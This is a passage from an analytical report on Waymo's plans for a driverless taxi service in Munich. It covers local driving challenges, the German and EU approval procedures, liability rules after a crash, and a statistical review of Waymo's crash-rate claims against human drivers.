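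Waymo's Denver service opened a week after the Munich announcement, so Kirstaedter's statement no longer holds for every snowy city. But it opened in late summer, and its first winter with public riders has only just begun. That winter should show whether the cars keep running in snow, whether they get stuck, and how often Waymo stops the service. The results will come in time to influence Munich, but for now nearly all of Waymo's experience with paying passengers comes from places with mild winters.

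Munich's winter will test a robotaxi service most on ordinary January mornings, when packed snow covers the side streets but taxi drivers still work and demand for rides is high. Nobody would expect the service to run in conditions like those of early December 2023, when more than 40 centimetres of snow closed the airport and stopped the city's buses and trams.

The schedule makes this harder because there is only one full winter between the announcement and the planned opening, and Waymo may spend much of it mapping the city with people driving. If this manual stage takes four or five months, as it did in London, the software will start driving in Munich around February 2027, near the end of the snow season. If the service then opens in late 2027, the cars will be starting their first Munich winter without anyone at the wheel.

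Waymo has allowed itself more time in Toronto, another snowy city, where it recently announced a service and aims to carry its first riders in 2028. Munich's schedule looks tight by comparison, though Waymo does not attribute Toronto's later date to winter, and Canadian permits may be the reason.

### Trams, cyclists and priority to the right

Trams run in mixed traffic on many Munich streets. They cannot swerve, they need a long distance to stop, and at some stops passengers step straight onto the road. While passengers are getting on or off, German law allows cars to pass on the right of the tram only at walking pace, and drivers must wait if necessary. Waymo already deals with streetcars in San Francisco, and its Munich page lists trams among the road users its sensors must account for. The main work is to program the German rule into the software and mark every such stop on the map. This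 seems one of the easier tasks, since trams follow rails and are therefore predictable.

Cyclists are less predictable, and Munich has far more of them than most American cities. They ride through narrow gaps between moving and parked cars, and on many one-way streets they may legally ride against traffic. A driver turning right must give way to a cyclist going straight, who may be approaching quickly from behind. A car overtaking a cyclist in town must leave at least 1.5 metres, so on a narrow street it may have to follow a bicycle for several hundred metres while human drivers behind it lose patience.

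Waymo says its sensors can distinguish cyclists from pedestrians and that its software predicts their movements and gives them ample space. The cars also use lights and sounds to signal their next move to people outside. Unlike a human driver turning right, the sensors can detect traffic in every direction at once. But a car that stops for every cyclist who might turn would be slow in Maxvorstadt, where many students travel by bike. The cars will have to give cyclists enough room and still get through the junction.

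Another unfamiliar rule is *rechts vor links* ("right before left"). At a junction without signs or traffic lights, drivers must give way to vehicles from the right, even when their own road looks bigger. The rule normally applies in the 30 km/h zones that cover much of residential Munich. American states have a similar rule for unmarked junctions, but city drivers there more often meet all-way stops, where the first car to arrive generally goes first.

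The rule is easy to program, since the map can show which junctions have no signs. Seeing the other car is harder, because parked vans often block the view to the right. And if four cars arrive from four directions at once, each has to wait for the one on its right. German drivers solve this by waving someone through, but a car with nobody in it cannot wave or reliably detect whether a wave is meant for it. The vision-language model that interprets a police officer's signals might help, but Waymo has not described how its cars would handle this situation. Driving in London and Tokyo gives Waymo little practice, since traffic in both cities keeps to the left.

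German road signs follow the 1968 Vienna Convention, an international treaty that standardised many road signs, and use symbols where American signs often use words. Exceptions to a sign's rule are usually written on a small plate below it. *Anlieger frei*, for instance, means that a closed road is open to people with business there, which might include a robotaxi collecting a resident. According to its Munich page, Waymo will gather data in the city to adapt its software to the signs, lane discipline and right-of-way rules.

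### Narrow streets and Oktoberfest

Many of Munich's residential streets have parked cars on both sides and room for only one moving car in the middle. When two cars meet, one has to pull into a gap or reverse. Waymo's planned car is about two metres wide, which makes this harder. The best evidence of how Waymo's cars might handle such streets comes from Tokyo, where the company says they confidently navigate narrow neighbourhood roads and move safely through dense crowds. The Tokyo cars have professional taxi drivers on board, and Waymo has not published how often those drivers take over. The takeover rate would be a better guide to performance in Munich than Waymo's description.

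Oktoberfest usually brings more than six million visits in just over two weeks. The festival ground is in Ludwigsvorstadt-Isarvorstadt, beside Schwanthalerhöhe, and both districts are on Waymo's test list. The police close roads around the festival ground, stewards redirect traffic, and people who have been drinking for hours wander off the pavement. Stopping rules can also change during the festival. An ordinary map would be wrong in several places, and many passengers would want to be picked up where the car could not go.

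Waymo's first known Munich cars appeared during the 2026 festival, so the people driving them may have recorded some of this traffic. Only one more Oktoberfest, in September 2027, comes before the planned opening. It would be the first with Waymo's software driving, and probably a useful rehearsal with safety drivers on board. Waymo has some experience of large events and is the official ride-hailing partner of Allegiant Stadium in Las Vegas. It could also keep its cars away from the festival ground for the two weeks.

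### The Jaguar and its successor

The Jaguar I-Pace expected in Munich is an ordinary electric SUV with a steering wheel and pedals that Waymo fits with its sensors and computer. The London cars use the fifth-generation Waymo Driver. Jaguar no longer makes the I-Pace, so Waymo cannot expand in Europe with this model for long.

The newer Ojai is a four-passenger van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and it runs the sixth generation of the system. When Waymo introduced this generation in 2024, Highways News' *Waymo driverless vehicles heading to Tokyo* reported that the van had a flat floor, more headroom and legroom, and sensors that should cope better with extreme weather. The flat floor would make getting in easier for some passengers, but it doesn't replace a wheelchair ramp.

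Popa reported that most of Waymo's cars in Denver are Ojais, so a good winter there would be evidence for the Ojai's newer sensors. It would not show that a Jaguar with the older sensors could handle winter in Munich. Waymo could still bring the Ojai or another vehicle to Germany, and it plans to test its system in a Toyota bZ4X in Japan in 2027. But a different vehicle would require further testing and German approval, and fifteen months leaves little time for that.

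### Whether fifteen months is enough

If the software starts driving in Munich with safety drivers in February 2027, Waymo would have about eight months of supervised tests before driverless tests begin in October. London has had roughly as much supervised driving so far and does not yet have a driverless service. In Miami, the first public rides began roughly two months after Waymo removed the safety drivers. The same interval in Munich would allow a limited opening in December. A delay of a few months at any stage, whether from the software or a permit, would push the opening into 2028.

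Waymo can make the launch easier by limiting where and when its cars drive, which Level 4 allows. It could begin with the wide streets of a few districts, leave out the most awkward junctions, and suspend the service when it snows. Its Las Vegas service opened with an area of about 24 square miles (62 square kilometres), a fifth of the size of Munich. With such limits, the technology could plausibly be ready for invited riders in part of the city by the end of 2027. A year-round service across all 17 test districts looks unlikely by then, unless the first winter in Denver goes very well and Waymo can apply what it learns there to its Munich cars.

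## The approvals Waymo needs in Germany

German law has allowed driverless cars on public roads since 2021, and it does not rule out a robotaxi service in Munich by the end of 2027. But a company needs four approvals before it can sell a driverless ride: one for the vehicle, one for the roads it will use, a registration for each car, and a licence to carry paying passengers (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026). The vehicle approval is the most doubtful. As of late April 2026, no Level 4 vehicle in Germany had one.

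### The 2021 act and its ordinance

The Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG) contains Germany's basic rules for motor vehicles. In 2021 parliament added sections 1d to 1l, which cover Level 4 self-driving cars. A federal ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), sets out the procedures and technical requirements.

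Under these rules, a car may drive itself only inside an operating area, a defined set of public roads that an authority has approved for it. Lawmakers wanted to allow many kinds of area, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a legal survey by the German parliament's research service. An area could be a single shuttle route or a large part of Munich.

Section 1e of the act requires the car to drive in its area without constant supervision, obey the traffic rules and detect its own limits. If it reaches one of those limits, develops a serious fault or loses its radio link, it must enter a "minimal-risk condition" by stopping in the safest place it can find and switching on its hazard lights. It must also put human life before property. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age.

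The rules divide responsibility among a maker, a keeper and a technical supervisor. The keeper (*Halter*) is the person or company that runs the car at its own expense, and is usually the one named on the registration. Waymo would probably count as the maker, since Jaguar supplies the car without the driving system. The keeper could be Waymo Germany GmbH or an operating partner. Most of the paperwork goes to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority.

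| Step | Who applies | Who decides | Deadline for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mapping | Normally nobody | Nobody | None |
| Trial permit | Keeper | KBA | None in the AFGBV |
| Operating permit for the vehicle | Maker | KBA | None in the AFGBV |
| Approval of the operating area | Keeper | Bavarian authority | None in the AFGBV |
| Registration of each car | Keeper | Local registration office | None in the AFGBV |
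| Passenger transport licence | Operator | City of Munich, for taxis and hire cars | Three months, extendable to six |

An applicant can generally sue a German authority that has not decided after three months and has no good reason for the delay. An incomplete application counts as a good reason. The right to sue also gives little leverage to a company that needs the same officials' goodwill for years.

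### Mapping and supervised tests

Waymo could start mapping in September without any of these approvals, because a person with a driving licence may drive an ordinary registered car through Munich. The added sensors must still meet the normal vehicle rules. The cameras film passers-by, so EU data protection law has applied since the first day of mapping.

Waymo's mapping cars may need a trial permit even while a person steers them. Section 16 of the AFGBV requires one for any car that serves the testing "or development" of self-driving functions, and mapping arguably serves development. Waymo does not appear to have announced a German trial permit, so it is unclear whether its cars have one.

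They will certainly need one when the software starts driving. The keeper has to show the KBA that it is competent and reliable, and submit a development plan describing the changes to the car, the functions it will test and how somebody will monitor them at all times. A permit normally lasts up to four years, and the KBA extends it by two years at a time if the conditions still hold. One permit could therefore cover all of Waymo's supervised testing in Munich. The KBA is used to granting them: by April 2026 it had approved about 250 trial vehicles for Level 3 or Level 4, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste learned from the authority. (At Level 3, the car drives itself in some situations but a person must take over when it asks.)

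The trial permit is easier to get for the Jaguar than for Waymo's newer Ojai. The car must first have ordinary vehicle approval, with the self-driving equipment added afterwards. The I-Pace, which Jaguar sold in Europe for years, meets this condition easily. The industry association Bitkom complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a list of proposed legal changes from February, that the condition puts vehicles designed from the start as robotaxis at a disadvantage. The condition may be one reason Waymo brought Jaguars to Munich, though the company has not said so.

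The permit's supervision requirement matters a great deal for Waymo's schedule. During trials of self-driving functions, a technical supervisor must be on site and able to override the system there, which in practice means a person in the car. The KBA can grant exemptions from most of the ordinance, but not from section 16, which contains this requirement. Passengers may ride along, although according to Bitkom the authorities usually treat them as a closed group that the company has selected in advance. Uber's current rides in Munich fit that pattern.

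A German trial permit does not cover the driverless tests Waymo usually runs before opening to the public. Waymo needs the operating permit and the approved operating area before its first trip with an empty driver's seat, even if that trip carries no paying passengers. If driverless tests have to begin in October 2027 for a December opening, both approvals must be in place by then.

### The operating permit for the vehicle

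The maker applies to the KBA for the operating permit (*Betriebserlaubnis*). It submits an operating manual, a functional description, a catalogue of test scenarios, and separate plans for preventing dangerous failures and for protecting the car against hackers. The KBA examines these documents and involves the federal cybersecurity agency in reviewing the hacking protections. The maker also provides a car free of charge so the KBA can check whether the described protections are installed.

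Approval requires tests as well as documents. The KBA chooses scenarios from the maker's catalogue to suit the planned operating area, and the car must also complete driving tests in real traffic. The KBA can give much of this work to an outside testing organisation.

Under Annex 1 of the AFGBV, the tests must be capable of showing that the car is safer than cars driven by people. The annex calls for empirical data to justify the choice of tests, which should suit Waymo, given how many driverless miles it has logged. But the annex does not specify how much safer the car must be, and the KBA would have to decide how much American data proves about driving in Munich.

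The manufacturer must also prove that the car can handle conditions that may occur in its operating area but that tests cannot reproduce. In Munich, these could well include some kinds of snow and ice. Waymo's first winter with passengers in Denver could therefore affect its application as well as its engineering. If Waymo lacks enough evidence, it could ask for a permit that excludes such weather.

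Bitkom also objects to the condition that the car's operation must neither impair traffic nor endanger anyone's life or health, which no vehicle could meet if it were read literally. Bitkom wants the wording to require the "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual test in international safety standards. The KBA probably already reads the condition this way, since the annex refers to such standards, but a company planning a large investment would prefer explicit wording.

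Software updates could cause delays even after the KBA has granted the permit, because the KBA must approve changes to the vehicle before anyone uses them. If Waymo discovered in December that its cars brake too late on slush, its engineers might have a correction within days, but the Munich cars would have to wait for the KBA's approval, and Waymo might have to keep them off the road until then. Bitkom wants the KBA to sort updates by how much they affect safety, as it already does for ordinary cars. The association of German public transport companies, VDV, likewise argues from its own pilot projects that an update that only makes the ride more comfortable should not trigger a new assessment of the whole system.

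Checking updates before release helps prevent a bad one from reaching every car in the fleet at once, but it could delay urgent corrections. Waymo updates its maps continuously, and it is unclear whether a map correction would count as a change to the vehicle.

### The roads and the number plates

Once the keeper has the operating permit, it can apply for an operating area. It must draw the proposed roads on a digital map, describe the service, and prove that a supervisor can deactivate the cars and authorise manoeuvres anywhere in the area at any time. Section 19a of Bavaria's ordinance on transport responsibilities (Gesetze Bayern, *ZustVVerk*) designates the authority that decides on the application.

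That authority checks whether the roads suit the vehicle the KBA has approved. The cars may not hinder traffic, add significantly to the normal danger on local roads, or conflict with other public interests. The ordinance names protection from pollution and noise as an example of such an interest. Complaints like those about Waymo's mapping cars in London could therefore carry legal weight in Munich, at least if the cars disturbed many residents' sleep.

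Unless the city is itself the designated authority, that authority must consult it (*im Benehmen*) but does not need its consent to approve the operating area. Munich's council could object to certain streets or ask for conditions, and the authority could approve the area anyway. Transport for London, by contrast, has a veto.

If Waymo wanted to use motorways, the federal motorway company would also have a say. Waymo could avoid this by staying on city streets, but a route to Munich airport would probably include a motorway. The company's involvement is therefore another obstacle to the cheaper airport rides that Roeder hopes for.

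One approval can cover many identical cars. The authority may also temporarily ban carrying passengers at first, which would let Waymo legally run the driverless tests that the trial permit excludes. The last stage before a public opening in Munich would probably work this way.

Bitkom has three complaints about the procedure. States and municipalities apply it differently, because the federal guide from 2024 is only a recommendation. Local authorities can pay experts to examine vehicle abilities that the KBA has already examined. It is also unclear whether adding a few neighbouring streets requires a complete new assessment. The last point would affect Waymo most, because it usually opens with a small area and enlarges it later. Each car's registration document also refers to the area approval, so an expansion could require new papers for the whole fleet.

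Registration should be the easiest step. The keeper submits the operating permit and the area approval, shows that it has liability insurance, and receives number plates for driverless operation. It must then check every car daily before service, beginning with a test drive, and inspect it fully every 90 days. The official roadworthiness test is due every six months, compared with every two years for most private cars. Bitkom considers the daily test drive outdated because the car can run its own diagnostics. The daily check also requires cars in a round-the-clock fleet to spend time at a depot.

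### The technical supervisor and the stored data

The technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) must be a person, not a company. The supervisor can deactivate the car. When the car has stopped and proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, the supervisor can authorise it. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. Waymo's remote assistance already works in a similar way.

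A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence and a clean enough record. The supervisor may use assistants who have at least three years' experience with transport or motor vehicles and who complete training and pass a practical test every year. Bitkom argues that an engineering degree is a poor indicator of whether somebody can handle a stranded robotaxi. It wants companies to be able to take on the role and divide the tasks among suitably trained staff, as Britain's planned system allows.

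The AFGBV does not limit how many cars one person may watch. In theory, one engineer with assistants could supervise a whole fleet, provided that someone can deactivate each car or authorise its manoeuvres whenever necessary. In practice, the limit depends on how often cars need help at the same time. The German rules also add work to each serious stop, because when a car enters the minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must investigate and document the cause before letting it continue. If the cause was a defect, a person must drive the car until it is repaired.

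An event like the San Francisco power cut would be hard to manage under these rules. If the mobile network also failed, the cars would have to stop because they had lost contact with the supervisor. Bitkom wants the law to state that a brief interruption, such as a switch between two networks, does not violate the requirement for contact "at any time". That seems reasonable, as long as a longer failure still stops the car. Waymo would also need enough people in Munich to reach stranded cars and drive some of them away by hand.

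Section 1g of the act requires the keeper to store data such as the car's position and speed, the weather, the times when the system was driving and the supervisor's interventions. The version that went to the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber of Germany's state governments, also requires the maker to equip the car so that the keeper can store this data, and to explain the privacy settings in simple language. The KBA and the Bavarian authority can use the records to check whether the permit holders meet their obligations.

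These records matter more when there is no driver to describe what happened. But Bitkom says the rules are too unclear about how long and in how much detail companies must keep data, so cautious operators store more than they may need. It proposes a short recording around each crash, which the keeper would delete after the investigation. Insurers cannot be sure how much of the data they may see under EU privacy law.

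### Taxi, hire car or pooled service

Anyone who carries passengers for money in Germany needs a licence under the Passenger Transport Act (Personenbeförderungsgesetz, or PBefG) and a place of business in the country. Waymo's Munich subsidiary could provide the place of business. Choosing which kind of licence to request is harder, because the act has no class for robotaxis.

A taxi may wait at a rank and pick up people who hail it. In return, it normally has to charge the city's fares and accept passengers within its area. The city can also limit the number of taxis. As a taxi operator, Waymo would gain little from the ranks, since its passengers book by app, and would lose control over its prices.

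A hire car with a driver (*Mietwagen*), the class most Uber cars belong to, may carry only passengers who have booked, and the operator sets the price. This class comes closest to what Waymo does. But the operator has to receive bookings at its place of business, and the car must return there after each ride unless it already has another booking. A robotaxi could therefore have to drive empty to a depot in Aschheim after a ride to the other side of the city.

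Since 2021 the act has also had a class for pooled services (*gebündelter Bedarfsverkehr*), which combine the bookings of people going in similar directions. Pooled cars have no general duty to return to base, but the licensing authority sets how much pooling it expects and can set minimum fares. Waymo carries one party at a time, so it would have to start combining bookings to qualify. A related class, for on-demand rides that count as public transport, better suits a project like MVG's vans.

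The choice would also affect wheelchair users. The act sets a guideline that taxi and pooled operators with at least 20 vehicles should make 5% of them accessible. It has no such guideline for hire cars, so none would apply to Waymo if it ran its cars that way.

Bitkom argues that the taxi and hire-car classes both assume a human driver, so it is unclear how they apply to robotaxis. It wants automatic bookings for driverless cars and no duty to return to base. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste are less worried about the licence itself, because they think the AFGBV's demands on keepers and supervisors probably already cover most of what a passenger licence would require of the operator.

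The act also lets authorities relax its rules for a limited time to test new kinds of transport. A hire-car licence with such an exemption therefore looks like Waymo's most practical option, although the company has not said what it will apply for. The exemption would let the licensing authority set conditions, which the taxi trade and some council groups would try to influence.

This is the only one of the four approvals with a firm deadline in its own law. The authority has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by up to three more. If it does not refuse in time, the licence counts as granted. The federal government is due to evaluate the 2021 reform of the act five years after it took effect, and Bitkom hopes this will lead to rules for driverless cars. Any new law would probably come too late to help a 2027 launch.

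### The EU route and the latest changes

Waymo could also seek approval for its vehicle under EU law. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a maker can obtain type approval for a fully automated driving system, including one in a car that still has a driver's seat. The KBA can grant this approval, which is then valid throughout the EU and would help with Waymo's planned launch in Madrid.

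For now, EU type approval of driverless cars is available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year across the EU. This limit would not restrict a launch in Munich, since even in Tokyo Waymo plans only around 100 cars. It could become a problem if Waymo wanted large fleets in several European cities, and it matters more to carmakers that hope to sell robotaxis to many operators.

The European Commission said in 2022 that the limit would let it gather experience and that it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024. The limit was still in force in May 2026. Even with EU approval, Waymo would still have to complete most of the German procedure, because Germany requires a separate approval of the operating area however the vehicle gets its permit.

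A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems was still to come when Bitkom made its proposals in February 2026. It would give manufacturers a common technical standard across many countries, but it would not cover which streets a car may use or whether it may carry paying passengers.

A German ordinance of July 2025 allows people to steer cars remotely. Waymo does not need this permission for its normal service because its remote staff do not steer the cars.

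The other change is the fifth act amending the Road Traffic Act, which the Bundestag passed on 26 March and the Bundesrat approved on 8 May (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). Its main aims are digital driving and vehicle papers and digital parking checks (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses*, 2026). The act also brings German terms for automated driving closer to international usage, which the KBA (2026) had supported at a parliamentary hearing.

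The AFGBV was also amended in May, and the amendment appears to include one change Bitkom wanted. The KBA can now exempt trial cars from general vehicle construction rules itself, so a company does not have to ask several bodies. The ordinance still requires an on-site supervisor during trials, a human technical supervisor, a full inspection every 90 days and KBA approval for changes to the vehicle, and it sets no deadline for the KBA.

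### How certain the legal position is

Hirte's phrase "legal certainty" fairly describes the statutes. Waymo can look up which approvals it needs and what most of them require, and the German system is already in force, unlike Britain's full rules. A 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste quote, similarly concluded that the basic framework was sufficient but the procedures still caused difficulties.

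On 27 April 2026, almost four years after the AFGBV took effect, the KBA stated that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit. All Level 4 projects were running as trials. In late September, Kizilirmak still described German services as mostly trials and pilots. It is unclear whether the KBA has granted a first permit since April. Volkswagen, with its ID. Buzz, and Mercedes-Benz, with a driverless S-Class, were both aiming to put Level 4 robotaxis into operation for business customers in 2026, so one of them may do so before Waymo.

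This does not prove that the KBA is slow, because companies may not have had vehicles good enough to submit, and waiting times for individual applicants do not seem to be public. Kizilirmak regards the long trial phase as an understandable result of a system that puts proof of safety before rapid growth. Approval also does not guarantee that people will use a product. The KBA approved Level 3 systems from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but both companies announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them because of high costs and weak demand.

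Waymo cannot look up how the KBA judged an earlier robotaxi, what evidence it accepted or how long it took. It is also unclear how some ordinary traffic rules apply to an empty car. For example, a driver must put out a warning triangle after a breakdown and help the injured after a crash. Bitkom wants lawmakers to settle who takes over such duties, so that companies do not have to interpret the rules themselves.

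According to IAA Mobility's *Waymo plans fully autonomous ride service in Munich for late 2027*, Waymo plans to complete the approvals while it maps and tests, and is already talking to authorities at several levels. That will save time, but some approvals have to wait for others, which adds to the time pressure. The keeper must include the vehicle's operating permit in the application for the operating area, and needs both the permit and the area approval to register the car for driverless use.

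If the Bavarian authority took three months, which is only an assumption, Waymo would need the KBA's permit by about July 2027 to begin driverless tests in October. Its software might have been driving in Munich for only five months by then. The KBA could rely on Waymo's much longer experience elsewhere, and Waymo could prepare the map of its operating area with the Bavarian authority in advance. But the schedule would still depend on the KBA quickly issuing one of its first Level 4 operating permits. An opening in late 2027 is legally possible, but 2028 looks more likely.

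As a fallback, Waymo could use a trial permit to carry selected passengers in late 2027 with a safety driver on board, much as Uber does now. This would not be a robotaxi service, although Waymo could call it a launch.

### Who pays after a crash

If a driverless Waymo car hits a cyclist in Maxvorstadt and breaks her leg, the car's keeper is strictly liable under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act and must compensate her even if nobody did anything wrong. She has to show that the car's operation caused the injury, but she does not have to find the error in the software. The keeper is exempt only in the case of force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, and a technical defect does not normally count as one. Her compensation may be reduced if she was partly to blame.

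An injured person can claim directly from the keeper's motor insurer. For self-driving cars, the law doubles the usual maximum under strict liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one crash, and to €2 million for property damage. Claims based on fault can exceed these limits. A technical supervisor who negligently fails to deactivate a dangerous car can also be personally liable, so the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor too. The injured person has to prove the supervisor's negligence.

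The maker is liable for defects in the product. Lawyers had long disputed whether software is a product, and a new EU directive states that it is. The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect in a very complex system. Germany has until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law, but in May the bill was still a ministry draft.

The insurer usually pays first and then tries to recover the money from the maker. Recovery can be slow because software errors are hard to prove and outsiders have limited access to the data. If Waymo is both maker and keeper, much of the dispute would stay inside one group of companies. If an operator such as Transdev becomes the keeper, it and Waymo will need to agree in their contract who bears the cost of a software error.

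The German insurer Allianz wants to keep this system. In *Liability and Safety*, Trüstedt argues on the company's behalf that a victim should not have to pursue a software maker, and that insurers should handle any claim against the maker afterwards. He also calls for a European database of all crashes in self-driving mode, which makers, authorities and insurers would run together. In Allianz's *Safety, trust, and liability*, the company's expert Stefan Sellschopp supports an EU-wide "driving license" that a self-driving system would have to earn by proving it can drive safely.

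These proposals would benefit Allianz, which would keep its role in every claim and get better data for setting prices. They would also benefit the injured cyclist, who would otherwise have to sue a company that has far more money and all the technical records.

The terms of Waymo's partnership with Allianz, which ntv linked to the German launch, are unclear. The partnership might provide the liability insurance that Waymo needs to register its cars, cover damage to the cars themselves, or include an exchange of crash data. An insurance contract does not change who is liable to crash victims or replace any of the approvals.

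## Whether the cars are safer than human drivers

On American city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per kilometre than human drivers. Waymo's own data show this, and so does a study by researchers at an institute funded by American car insurers. The evidence on deaths is much more limited, and no comparable crash data exist yet for Waymo in Europe. The evidence that the cars would be safer than human drivers in Munich is therefore weaker than the figures in Waymo's announcement suggest.

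### What "16 times fewer" means

In August, Waymo claimed 16 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That would mean avoiding 15 of every 16 crashes, a 94% reduction. The claimed 14 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians would be a 93% reduction, and the claimed 6 times fewer with cyclists would be an 83% reduction. Percentages are easier to compare because multiples grow quickly as the reduction approaches 100%. A 90% reduction means 10 times fewer crashes, and a 95% reduction means 20 times fewer.

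The claim matches Waymo's data to the end of March 2026, when its cars had driven 220.6 million miles (355 million kilometres) with nobody at the wheel. Over that distance, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. At least one language version of its Munich page, the Japanese one, wrongly gives the 94% figure for all injury crashes.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

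The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated cars. Until June 2025, the rule covered even very minor contact. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely call the police over a scratched bumper, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

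On its safety data page, Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death, which both sets of records should contain. It counts these crashes regardless of who caused them and includes injuries to people both inside and outside the car.

The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo calculates it by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-recorded crashes there by the distance people drove. It leaves out freeways (motorways) because its cars have driven most of their driverless distance on other roads. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense districts with more crashes, so a citywide average would understate the human crash rate in some places and overstate it in others.

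The third correction is for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the counts of crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

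Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo measures how often each of its own cars crashes, so it needs a per-vehicle rate for human drivers too. An American crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so using crashes per mile instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

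### The latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
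| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The largest reduction in the number of crashes was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 404. The smallest percentage reduction was in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, or 48% fewer. Careful driving does less to prevent rear-end crashes, because a car that stops properly can still be hit from behind.

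The serious-injury figure rests on very few crashes. The March data behind the Munich claim imply three serious-injury crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have about 50, or about 17 times as many. One more crash would have reduced that multiple to about 12, and one fewer would have raised it to 25.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. This one assumes that serious crashes happen independently of one another, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. If Waymo's true average over this distance were λ crashes, the probability of three or fewer would be e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6), which falls to 2.5% when λ is about 8.8. The probability of three or more falls to 2.5% when λ is about 0.62. The 95% confidence interval for the true average therefore runs from about 0.62 to 8.8 crashes.

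Compared with the 50 crashes expected from human drivers, this gives a reduction of 82% to 99%, or about 6 to 80 times fewer crashes. Even the low end is a large improvement. But "16 times" is only a rough estimate, and the interval accounts only for chance, not for possible errors in the benchmark.

The latest peer-reviewed study in this series, by Kusano and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres). In its summary, Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The June figures are very similar, although they cover almost five times the distance and add a new city, Atlanta. That consistency is encouraging, and Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute made the same point about results across cities in a June post by Waymo (2026).

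### Studies from outside the company

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the report of every automated-car crash from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police after only 22% of the crashes if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police records from the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

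Over about 50 million miles (80 million kilometres), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo found.

The two groups found nearly the same reduction, which is more impressive because they used very different benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues did not add unreported crashes or weight the districts by how much Waymo drove in them, so their injury rate for human drivers was only about 40% of the rate Waymo used. They balanced this by leaving out the Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported.

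Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure comes from just two Waymo crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers. The confidence interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high, so the study doesn't show whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo's newer data contain nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers, which is much stronger evidence that the cars are safer for cyclists. But nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this with a sample of that size.

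Insurance claims provide another check, since they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles (41 million kilometres) by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Because these are liability claims, they reflect who was to blame better than crash counts do.

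*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the types of crashes involving driverless cars from Waymo and its competitors. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind, while driverless cars hit the other vehicle only about once for every eight times they are hit. Jang found no sign that unusual braking by the driverless cars caused this pattern, though the method cannot rule it out.

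### Objections to the statistics

One objection is that Waymo is evaluating itself, since its researchers designed the benchmark and the company has a great deal to gain from a good result. Waymo replies that journals have reviewed its methods, that the law requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

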